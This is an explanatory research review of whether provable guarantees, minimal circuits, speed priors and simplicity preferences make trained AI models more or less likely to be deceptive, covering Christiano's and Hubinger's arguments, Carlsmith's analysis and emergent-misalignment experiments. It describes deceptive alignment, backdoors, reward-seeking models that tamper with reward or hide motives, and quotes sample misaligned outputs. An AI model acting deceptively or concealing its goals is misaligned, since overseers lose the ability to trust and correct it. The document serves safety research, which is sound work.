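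Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the noise stays small. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem, because there would be no such reason to find.

### Will proofs work for large models?

ARC, which funded the study, concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A large model has many more parts than the networks studied, so a proof would have to rule out many more irrelevant interactions. ARC compares this to proving that a gas will spread across a room, which is easy to predict, but in some formal models no one can prove it. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which estimate the errors instead of assuming the worst about them.

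However, an estimate is not a guarantee, because it can miss a backdoor (bad behaviour that a particular input triggers) that nobody has pointed out. ARC hopes that building the explanation during training will catch backdoors, but it has not shown that this works for a large model.

Gross and colleagues don't settle whether proofs will scale to larger networks. They argue that proofs are difficult because networks are difficult to understand, so proofs will scale if faithful interpretability does. Their result for networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers is encouraging. Brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

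That result shows that proofs can handle a vast number of inputs, but it leaves open whether they can handle many layers, because these networks also have only one. Errors can compound far more in a deep network. On present evidence, ARC's pessimism about worst-case proofs for whole language models looks justified.

### Using proofs to compare explanations

Proofs can help settle disagreements about small models, even if they never scale to large ones. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in succession.

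Two teams had already explained networks of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues held that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them, while Stander and colleagues held that each neuron helps rule out a family of answers, such as all answers that move a certain object to a certain place. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. This structure implies that an idealised version of the network treats every pair of inputs in essentially the same way, so running that version on one pair is enough to establish its accuracy on all of them.

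The proof compares the real network with the idealised one. It calculates how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network, then puts an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could differ. Wherever the lead is bigger than that bound, the real network must also be right.

They trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

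Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them departed from the new explanation in identifiable ways. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Without the proofs, they might have assumed that one explanation fitted all 100. An experimental test might not have revealed the mistake. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation by altering the networks' internal values and observing the effects, but Wu and colleagues got similar effects in a network that that explanation could not fit.

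A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues caution that a useless bound is much weaker evidence against one. Stander and colleagues' observations about individual neurons were correct for all the networks but incomplete. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also takes judgement, and a clumsy proof may assume worse cases than it needs to.

### Towards language models

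Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to construct them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers of a model with one shared set of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and e is the error in the description of that layer, then

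error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + e

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the error limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error from a single layer. For the main test model, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories, the method gives informative bounds within some layers but not for the whole model.

Part of e comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time. Training crosscoders to reduce this overlap raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activations. This makes the description easier to check, but the bound for the whole model is still useless.

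Developers could also change the network to fit the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a promising test but considers extending them to much larger models an open problem. It lists a forthcoming study by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. If further training could remove the unexplained noise, a proof would have less noise to bound. The guarantee would then apply to the altered network, so developers would have to release that network instead of the original.

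Two other papers prove properties of the explanation itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for finding model circuits with provable guarantees over a continuous range of inputs, not just a set of test examples. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study replacement models, which are sparser networks trained to imitate a model's internal computation. In five families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama, they found that minor changes to the input could change which feature was dominant, and therefore the explanation a person would give. Their method certifies a limit on how far the replacement can depart from the original under such changes, and accounting for this check during training makes the limit much tighter.

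### What the guarantee covers

Gross and colleagues bound average accuracy on lists drawn at random, with every list equally likely. Their proofs handle the lists in groups, so someone who expects a different mix can reweight the groups to get a new bound, though it may be much looser. The proofs don't cover inputs outside the stated set.

A proof of high accuracy also doesn't show that a model is safe. A deceptive model could answer every question in the stated set correctly, and a proof that its accuracy is 1 would be valid. The general form of the theorem allows any score with a formal definition, so in principle a proof could put an upper bound on how often a model causes a specified harm. But the harm would have to be defined formally, and while "outputs the largest number" is easy to define that way, nobody has a comparable definition of "does not mislead the user".

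Even with a good definition of harm, the bounds would have to be far tighter. To show that a model causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million uses, a proof would have to leave less than 0.0001% of uses without a guarantee of safe behaviour. The cubic proof, the tightest of the compact ones, leaves 4.7% of lists (almost 800,000) without a guarantee, even though the network gets nearly all lists right.

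## Would deception make a model's circuit larger?

If a proof of accuracy can't distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one, the model's size might. A dishonest cashier has to keep a private tally and watch for the owner's car, and a deceptive model might also need machinery that an honest one doesn't. Christiano made this idea precise in 2018 by conjecturing that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem is not deceptive. Size here means the number of gates, which can differ greatly from the length of an explanation.

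The number of gates in a circuit measures how much computation it does. A short program can loop for a billion steps, but a Boolean circuit has no loops, so repeated steps need repeated gates unless someone finds a shortcut. Preferring small circuits therefore penalizes long deliberation. This is why Christiano could doubt that minimal circuits are deceptive while expecting deception among short programs with unlimited running time.

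### Skipping to "yes"

Suppose a circuit predicts what a person will do next. If it is deceptive, one part computes whether predicting well serves the circuit's own goal, which for now it does, and the rest makes the prediction. In *Open question*, Christiano points out that a smaller circuit could replace the first part with a fixed "yes". That would save gates and also remove the computation that might one day have output "no". He reaches the same conclusion by noting that a deceptive circuit that predicts well must do the predicting somewhere inside it, so it already contains a smaller circuit for that task.

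The conjecture needs an exception for tasks that require deception, since a circuit that predicts a con artist's next lie may have to reproduce the con artist's reasoning. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of the debate, therefore limits the claim to tasks that a model can solve without deception.

Christiano had no proof, and one difficulty was that nobody had precisely defined the deceptive circuits he had in mind. Another was that the reasoning about whether to perform well can be tangled up with the rest of the circuit. It is easy to remove if it is in a separate part, but a circuit can be cryptographically obfuscated, which means scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can separate its steps. No efficient procedure can turn an obfuscated deceptive circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. The most natural proof would have been such a procedure, so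 obfuscation rules out most of the obvious strategies.

Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture, which is only that a smaller circuit exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Scrambling a circuit also tends to add gates, so an obfuscated circuit is unlikely to be the smallest one.

### A small circuit that searches

Hubinger's counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* is a circuit that searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and runs whatever it finds. The circuit uses no gates to decide whether to perform well, yet on some task the policy it finds is deceptive.

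The argument starts with a family of tasks such as "label this image, given these labelled examples", where each task has its own examples. A circuit could contain a lookup table with a ready-made policy for every task, or one learning procedure that takes the examples, finds a policy that fits them and runs it. Suppose each ready-made policy takes 10,000 gates and the learning procedure takes 5 million. For 100 tasks, the lookup table is smaller, at 1 million gates. For 1,000 tasks, it takes 10 million, twice as many as the learning procedure. Hubinger expects the smallest circuit to be a lookup table when there are few tasks, but the table grows with every added task while the learning procedure stays the same size.

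Suppose the search finds a deceptive policy for one of the tasks. A search that uses few gates will return a policy that is easy to find, which may not be the smallest. Perhaps the deceptive policy takes 10,000 gates and an honest one would take 8,000. Building the honest policy into the circuit would still add 8,000 gates rather than save 2,000, because the other tasks need the 5 million gates of the learning procedure.

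The remaining step turns the family into a single task. Hubinger treats each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model that consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the chances of moving between states, and a reward for each step. He puts the states of all the tasks into one large process and allows no moves from one task's states to another's. A run of the combined process begins in one of the tasks at random and stays there. If there are n tasks and Vᵢ(c) is the reward that circuit c can expect on task i, its expected reward in the combined process is

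(V₁(c) + V₂(c) + … + Vₙ(c)) / n

This is also its average reward over the family. A circuit therefore meets a given average standard on the family exactly when it meets that standard on the combined task, so the same learning procedure is the smallest circuit for both. When a run begins in the bad task, that circuit finds and runs the deceptive policy, so the combined task is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

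The construction supports a conclusion about deception only if two premises are true. The first is that for some natural family of tasks, the smallest circuit works by searching for policies. Hubinger believes this because people solve such tasks with machine learning. The second is that the search yields a deceptive policy on at least one of those tasks. Here he relies on the suspicion that quick searches tend to find simple policies and that simple policies often have bad goals.

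Even if both are true, the construction shows only that a deceptive minimal circuit exists for some task. That refutes Christiano's conjecture as a general rule, but it doesn't show whether small circuits are deceptive less often than large ones. A likelihood ratio depends on those frequencies.

### Why search for the answer?

One commenter on Hubinger's post objected to the first premise, arguing that the smallest circuit could contain the result of a search without the search itself. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the recogniser themselves, but the smallest circuit is the smallest one that exists, whether or not anyone knows how to write it. For a set of tasks, it could work out which task it faces and then run the best policy for it. This is the same argument as Christiano's skip to "yes", applied to a different piece of reasoning.

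Hubinger replied that this confuses small circuits with fast programs. A program can keep a huge table in memory and read only one entry, but a circuit has to include the whole table. For example, if a table has an entry for every possible input of 30 binary digits, a circuit can find the right entry in about 30 rounds, each of which halves the number of candidates. The usual way of building that circuit still takes more than a billion gates, because the table has more than a billion entries. The table therefore does well on depth (the number of gates a signal passes through from input to output) but badly on size (the total number of gates).

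He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. No table can cover infinitely many functions, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. Even for a large finite set, a table seems hard to justify. The critic accepted that a table would fail on infinitely many inputs, but expected the best solution to be a collection of good heuristics that solve each problem directly.

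The bowl example makes a good case that some minimal circuits search, but gradient descent on a bowl searches over numbers, which cannot be deceptive. Hubinger's construction requires a search over policies complex enough to have goals and reason about training. The smallest circuit for a large family of image tasks may well adapt to the examples it receives without searching over such policies.

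*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) also doubts that training favours explicit search, which often takes a lot of computation. It suggests that people expect models to contain search with a simple goal because they prefer programs with short descriptions. John Wentworth replied that some heuristics are useful across many problems and that search has a recursive structure, both of which would favour search.

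### A proof that works for any property

Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". The word could be replaced by any property that a circuit may have on an input, such as "outputs an even number", and the proof would still hold. The proof also doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a set with one member. The proof therefore shows only that two open questions are equivalent.

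Hubinger agreed that the result could be made more general. He said he had described the search because it gives a plausible reason to believe the assumptions in the case of deception. That seems the right way to read the argument. The mathematics is sound but easy, and nearly all of the disagreement is about the two assumptions, which nobody in the exchange proved.

### Penalising computing time

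Developers can't pick the smallest circuit by hand, but they might train models under a penalty for computation. Alignment researchers call a preference for less computation a speed prior. A prior here means how strongly a training process favours each possible program before it sees any data.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger lists several measures of speed, including circuit size, circuit depth, and the average or maximum number of steps that a program takes. A penalty on steps alone doesn't define a proper prior, because infinitely many programs can finish within a given time and their probabilities would not add up to one. The prior must also penalise description length. A penalty on circuit size doesn't need this addition, because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, and the number of gates is already a kind of description length.

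*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs that would all behave well in training. All three plan and represent the fact that there is a world outside training.

| Program | What it does on each task | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Pursues a stored approximation of the training goal | Medium | Shortest |
| Simple deceptive | Works out that it must pass training and what training rewards, then does that | Shortest | Longest |
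| Fast deceptive | Checks whether training is over and, if not, pursues the stored goal | Longest | Slightly longer than honest |

The fast deceptive program might check for something developers can't fake, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factored. This program is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so neither a penalty on length nor a penalty on running time favours it.

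The simple deceptive program is a more serious rival, because it saves the bits that the honest program uses to store its goal. Suppose it saves b bits and takes t extra steps, and the training process treats each step as equivalent to w bits. The honest program then has the better score if

w × t > b

If the deceptive program saves 200 bits but takes 50,000 more steps, the honest program has the lower total penalty whenever 250 steps are penalised more than one bit. The post argues that most reasonable penalties would favour honesty, because rediscovering a fact means considering several wrong candidates first, and storing it usually incurs a smaller penalty. It calls this intuition vague and suggests measuring how many steps trade off against one bit in existing models.

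Its practical proposal is to start training with very little computation per action and raise the limit in small steps until the model performs well. Any deceptive program has to do everything the honest one does and also plan, so the honest program should become possible first. This assumes the steps are small enough that no single step makes both possible.

Memory between tasks would undermine the scheme, because a model that can carry information from one task to the next needs to work out the training goal only once. Spread over a million tasks, the 50,000 extra steps come to a twentieth of a step per task, plus the time to look up the result. Hubinger raises the same objection, and the post recommends avoiding memory between tasks. The post also sets aside models that acquire a bad goal early in training and only later learn enough to hide it. A preference among finished programs might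 not prevent this.

The effect of penalising computation time also depends on whether developers measure the average or the maximum number of steps. Paul Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, explored ways to make training favour programs that use less computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports his conclusion that penalising the average is safer than penalising the maximum. If the hardest input takes 10 million steps and a typical one takes 1 million, a limit on the maximum leaves 9 million steps free for scheming on a typical input, whereas a penalty on the average counts those steps. However, penalising the average gives little protection against rare behaviour. A model that spends 10 million extra steps on one input in a million adds only ten steps to its average.

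A strong penalty may also make models perform worse. Hubinger imagines a model that learns the physics of balls bouncing in a box. If balls mostly hit their near neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for those collisions and fails once the balls mix. A simple program would apply a general rule to any two balls. With varied enough training data, the model might still learn the general rule under a circuit-size penalty. Overall, he thinks favouring speed probably increases safety but might make models less competitive. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of his later argument, is more pessimistic. It accepts that deceptive models use more computation than aligned ones, but considers a penalty on computation unlikely to be viable because it would reduce performance.

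### Passing the penalty on to an inner search

Hubinger's construction is also a problem for speed priors, because the fastest search doesn't generally find the fastest program, since looking for a faster program takes more time. A penalty on the whole model's computing time may therefore produce a fast search that finds a slow, simple and possibly deceptive policy. Researchers use the term "forwarding" the prior for making the penalty apply to the inner search as well.

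The survey describes three attempts by James Lucassen. In one, he modelled the inner search as a procedure that runs one program for a step, then adds a second and runs both for a step, and so on. Changing how quickly it adds programs changes how much it favours short programs over fast ones. Lucassen wanted a balance at which the search favoured by the outer penalty would apply that same penalty. But small changes produced large jumps, and he could not find such a balance.

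He also considered circuits shaped like trees, in which each gate's output goes to only one place. Different tasks then can't share gates, so the smallest tree for several tasks has to contain the smallest tree for each. This removes the gap that Hubinger's argument relies on, but trees can be much larger, because they must recompute an intermediate result each time it is needed. For example, a circuit can test whether the number of 1s among 64 binary digits is odd by combining the digits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, with four gates per pair. This takes 252 gates with sharing and 5,460 as a tree, and the difference grows with the number of digits. According to the survey, such trees are not expressive enough for interesting problems.

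The third idea was to make the search explicit. A model would either answer directly or output a program to continue the search, and developers would apply the penalty to the program that finally produced the answer. This requires tasks that divide neatly into subtasks and changes to the model's architecture. Earlier stages might also discard the fast programs before the penalty could select them.

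Hubinger doubts that forwarding is a particular weakness of speed priors. The simplest search procedure need not search for the simplest programs by the same standard of simplicity either. Speed is therefore no worse than simplicity in this respect, but neither guarantees what an inner search will find.

### Trained networks are not minimal circuits

Christiano thought the conjecture mattered little in practice, because realistic training strongly favours simplicity, for instance by using the same weights in many places. He valued it as a clear case for developing concepts. Ordinary training also does not reward a network for finishing early. Developers usually fix the number of layers in advance, and the network uses all of them on every input. A network that stopped reasoning about its own interests would be no smaller and no faster, so nothing in this set-up forces it to skip to "yes".

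There is also strong reason to think that no practical training method could reliably find minimal circuits. According to the survey, an efficient solution to the minimal circuit problem would mean that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, do not exist. Private-key cryptography depends on these functions, so a practical training method that always found the smallest circuit would threaten much of modern encryption. Training might still get close to the minimum on the tasks that matter, but then safety would depend on how close. If an honest circuit needs 10 billion gates and deceptive reasoning adds 5,000, a method that comes within 1% of the minimum could return either circuit.

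Which program is fastest also depends on the machine. The survey gives the example of checking whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. On an idealised computer with one tape, the best method takes time proportional to N log N for a string of length N. Adding a second tape, onto which the 0s can be copied, reduces this to time proportional to N. A speed penalty based on one machine could therefore select a different program from one based on the other, and neither machine is much like a neural network.

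When researchers call a model circuit minimal, they mean that it contains no unnecessary components of the network. They do not measure the smallest Boolean circuit that could do what a large model does. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests six published model circuits for minimality, as well as for how well they preserve the model's behaviour and how far the behaviour is confined to them. A model circuit can pass the minimality test even if a much smaller Boolean circuit would produce the same behaviour, because the test compares it only with parts of the same network.

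Even if someone had a gate count for a model, it would be hard to interpret without knowing the size of an honest circuit for the same task. Training leaves so much unnecessary circuitry that an honest network could easily be larger than a deceptive one. The length of an explanation is no substitute for a gate count. Of the three programs in the table, the simple deceptive one has the shortest description but the longest running time, so it could need more gates than the honest program despite having a shorter explanation.

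## When training prefers a simpler solution, is it a safer one?

The simple deceptive program has a short description because it works out the training goal instead of storing it. In 2022 Hubinger argued more generally that a preference for simplicity favours deceptive models. To produce an honest model, training has to find the specific goal the developers intended, which may be complicated. But a great many goals can motivate deception. A model whose goal is to maximise hydrogen over the next century has a reason to behave well in training, and so does one whose goal is to maximise paperclips. Training can therefore produce a deceptive model with a very simple goal.

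As Carlsmith describes it, Hubinger's analysis splits a model into three parts and adds up their complexity:

complexity of the model = world model + optimisation procedure + goal

Honest and deceptive models have the same world model and the same optimisation procedure in this analysis, so the goal decides which is simpler.

The argument works only if training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others, which should raise its reward. He also mentions evidence, which he has not looked into in depth, that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions more often than complex ones. In that case, the preference would exist before training begins.

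The intended goal also has to be complicated, but it may not be. "Act in accordance with human values" probably is, but developers might train a model to do something simpler, such as collect gold coins. Hubinger himself has suggested, with coauthors, that "minimise next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is part of why he is less worried about deception arising while a language model learns to predict text.

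### How much would a simpler goal save?

Hubinger measures simplicity by how long the model's algorithm is when rewritten as a program. Carlsmith suspects that many discussions of this measure assume an objective simplicity that every programming language tracks imperfectly, and he doesn't want to rely on that assumption. He estimates simplicity in parameters instead, because training has a limited number of them to use.

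He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts this complex and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes about a million parameters on average. If the simplest deceptive goal took a single parameter, a deceptive model without the concept of honesty would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of its capacity.

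Even that is too generous, because a deceptive model still has to understand what its developers want in order to look as if it wants the same thing. The comparison therefore depends on how much complexity it adds to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Hubinger pictures this as a pointer, an instruction to "go for that" aimed at some part of the world model. It isn't obvious why pointing at a complicated concept should take more parameters than pointing at a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who has learned both concepts may find them equally easy to pursue.

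Some goals could still be simpler to specify than others. If a model stored its concepts in a numbered list, "go for item 15" would be shorter than "go for item 125,355", and a deceptive model could use whichever suitable goal came earliest. Carlsmith puts a rough limit on this advantage. A list of 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, needs at most 50 bits per entry. At one parameter per bit, a goal of average length would take at most 50 more parameters than the shortest one, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He warns that the details could get tricky.

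How much a 50-parameter advantage matters depends on how training favours simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other work, an advantage this small makes almost no difference. But if training resembles a random draw in which each extra bit halves a program's chances, 50 bits would make the simpler program about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Real training probably doesn't distinguish programs that finely. If it did, the same arithmetic would count heavily against deception once deceptive reasoning took more than 50 bits of its own.

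### The cost of deceptive reasoning

Hubinger's sum assumes that both kinds of model use the same optimisation procedure, so it leaves out any such extra requirement. Carlsmith doubts that assumption, because a deceptive model has to work out why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, which may take extra parameters as well as extra computing time.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares deceptive models with models that pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Both kinds are simple because they have one goal that applies everywhere. But a deceptive model also has to check whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the check never changes what the model does and might disappear or never form. This is the same shortcut as Christiano's skip to "yes", except that training finds it instead of a search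 for the smallest circuit.

Nobody has measured how many parameters this reasoning takes in a large model. A single attention head in the smallest version of GPT-2 has nearly 200,000 weights, so a check that used even a thousandth of one head would cancel a saving of 50 parameters. But Carlsmith's point about reusing concepts applies to reasoning too. A capable model already makes plans, so planning around its own training might take few additional parameters. The simplicity argument therefore depends on how two small, unknown numbers compare, and it can't settle whether deceptive models are simpler overall.

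Even if the check did disappear, the model would want reward, which is not what the developers intended either. Redwood Research thinks developers would probably notice such a model at first, for example because it tampers with its own reward when given a real chance. Training against those signs could then produce a model that hides its motives better.

The simplicity argument also implies that training should settle on the simplest long-term goal there is, if it selects very strongly for simple goals and the route it takes through possible models doesn't matter. Oddly, that goal might be to maximise hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins and hydrogen never came up. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. Someone could reply that goals that matter during training become easier to represent, and so simpler. But the same reasoning would make the intended goal and reward itself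 simpler too, since they matter most of all during training.

### Does it matter how many deceptive goals there are?

People often argue that because far more goals lead to deception than to honesty, training will probably find a deceptive one. In a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns the answers to 20 of 30 yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the remaining ten, and only one is right every time. If all these ways were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, yet trained networks often do well on questions they haven't seen. Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat possibilities as equally likely whenever there is no obvious reason to prefer one. They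 also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal.

Hubinger replied that the count should cover programs or weight settings, not functions. In a model with 100 bits to set, a rule that fixes 30 of them leaves 2⁷⁰ possible settings, while a rule that fixes 40 leaves 2⁶⁰, so a random draw is 1,024 times as likely to land on the shorter rule. On this view, networks generalise because general rules tend to be short.

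The reply answers the objection, but it also changes the argument, which now depends on how many bits a deceptive model needs in total rather than on the number of deceptive goals alone. Carlsmith warns against confusing the counting argument with an argument about simplicity, since training may be likely to select some deceptive model even if every individual deceptive model is more complicated than an honest one. He thinks the counting argument is strongest without an appeal to simplicity, but that version doesn't answer Belrose and Pope's example.

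### An experiment with bad medical advice

These arguments are about imagined models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares two solutions that real language models can learn from the same data, one much more harmful than the other.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on harmful examples from one narrow area. Betley and colleagues discovered it when models they had trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* notes that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result.

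Soligo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write harmless questions on subjects such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers. Then they asked each model eight open-ended questions, collected 400 answers, and had another language model rate them. Every model became broadly misaligned. One answer recommended that doctors perform unnecessary surgery for extra money, and another called men "warriors and leaders" whom women must support. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a version fine-tuned on insecure code.

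A model could fit the medical data by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally otherwise, but training one to do so was surprisingly hard. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Soligo and colleagues tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. When they added enough good advice to remove the general misbehaviour, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

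They succeeded by penalising the model directly for changing its behaviour outside medicine. The penalty was the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

| Fine-tuning | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
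| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Penalty for changes outside medicine | Up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore learn the narrow behaviour, but without the penalty it learns the broad one.

### In what sense was the broad solution simpler?

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions in three forms. One was a single list of numbers added to the model's activations, and the other two were small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stayed fixed. All three acted on one layer of a 48-layer model.

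They measured a solution's efficiency by how well it fitted the training data for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss, the penalty for failing to predict the training answers. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change than the broad ones to reach their best fit, and even then their loss was higher.

Their measure of stability was how quickly the fit got worse when they disturbed the solution. They replaced the learned numbers x with

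x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If x and y are the same size, so is the result. With ε = 0.6, for example, it combines 0.8 of the original with 0.6 of the noise. At every noise level the narrow solutions lost more accuracy than the broad ones.

They also removed the penalty and continued training models that had learned the narrow behaviour. These models went back to the broad solution and became generally misaligned. More worryingly, some models trained with a weak penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but the general misbehaviour appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. The training had suppressed the broad solution without replacing it, and testing only the models' answers would have missed this.

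One possible reason for the difference is that a narrow solution has to check whether the question is medical before giving bad advice, and that check can fail. The usual training loss penalises rare, confident mistakes very heavily. Suppose a broad model gives each word of the bad advice a probability of 0.6, which makes its average loss 0.74 bits. A narrow model gives 0.8 when its check works, but 0.001 the one time in twenty that the check fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.76, but so is its average loss, at 0.80 bits. Training would then favour the broad model. This doesn't explain why a capable model would fail to recognise a medical question so often, and Soligo and colleagues have not confirmed that it does.

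None of these measurements is a description length, and a small change to the weights need not have a short description. The results do agree with the everyday sense of simplicity, since "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine". By another standard, though, the broad solution is the bigger change, because its answers differ from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's do, even on medical questions. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

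Still, the experiment is direct evidence against the training claim. A narrow solution and a broad one both fit the data, and ordinary training produced the broad one. The broad solution was simpler, as measured by efficiency and stability, but much more harmful.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea that hidden behaviour requires extra complexity. A model that misbehaves only on medical questions has a condition attached to its misbehaviour, as does a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching. In this case the condition added measurable complexity, and the preference for simplicity made the misbehaviour easier to see. Soligo and colleagues consider emergent misalignment not very dangerous because it is so obvious. However, recognising a medical question is very different from judging whether developers are watching, so the experiment provides little evidence about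 how much complexity a deceptive model's condition would add.

### Does good behaviour spread too?

If training favours broad solutions, good examples might also have broad effects. OpenAI tested this by adding a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction to a model's usual training. The added training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for problems including deception and flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*.

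Together with the medical experiment, this suggests that a preference for broad solutions amplifies whatever the training data reward. That would help developers with good data, but if the data contain a flaw they haven't noticed, the model could end up with the same flaw everywhere.

### How reliable is the emergent misalignment result?

Soligo and colleagues may have found the broad solution only because of the way they trained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 training schedules with one model and one dataset, looking for one that led to a better solution. None produced a model that fitted the data equally well and was better aligned in general. This supports the view that unconstrained training prefers the broad solution, at least for that model and dataset.

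A more serious challenge concerns what the broad solution is. Soligo and colleagues had found that misalignment corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Adding a vector of 5,120 numbers to the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model made it misbehave, and removing the same direction from a misaligned model made it behave again. Models fine-tuned on different harmful data had very similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It looked as though fine-tuning had led each model to the same existing concept of being bad.

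Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity depends on the format of the data. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but both datasets consist of people asking for advice. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

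They also used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations were from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, more distant prompts got less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning there was almost no such pattern.

So "be bad everywhere" is too simple a description of what these models learn. How simple a solution is depends on what the original model already represents and which prompts it represents as similar. This fits Carlsmith's point about goals, that the relevant complexity is the extra complexity given what the model already knows. It doesn't undermine the comparison between narrow and broad medical models, but that comparison used only one kind of data, in the format from which bad behavior spreads most easily.

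*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples could undo misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. Any claim about which solution training prefers has to rule out superficial causes like answer length.

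### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning gives a different kind of advantage to general solutions, because a habit that works in many tasks gets more practice than a habit that works in one. *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model. On each task, the model being trained either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills particular to that task. Its expected reward is

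p × r + (1 − p) × s,

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, r is the reward it expects when it does, and s is the reward it expects when it doesn't. As long as r is greater than s, training raises p. But s also rises with practice. If p starts close to zero, the model rarely reasons about reward, training seldom gets to reinforce it, and the local skills may catch up first.

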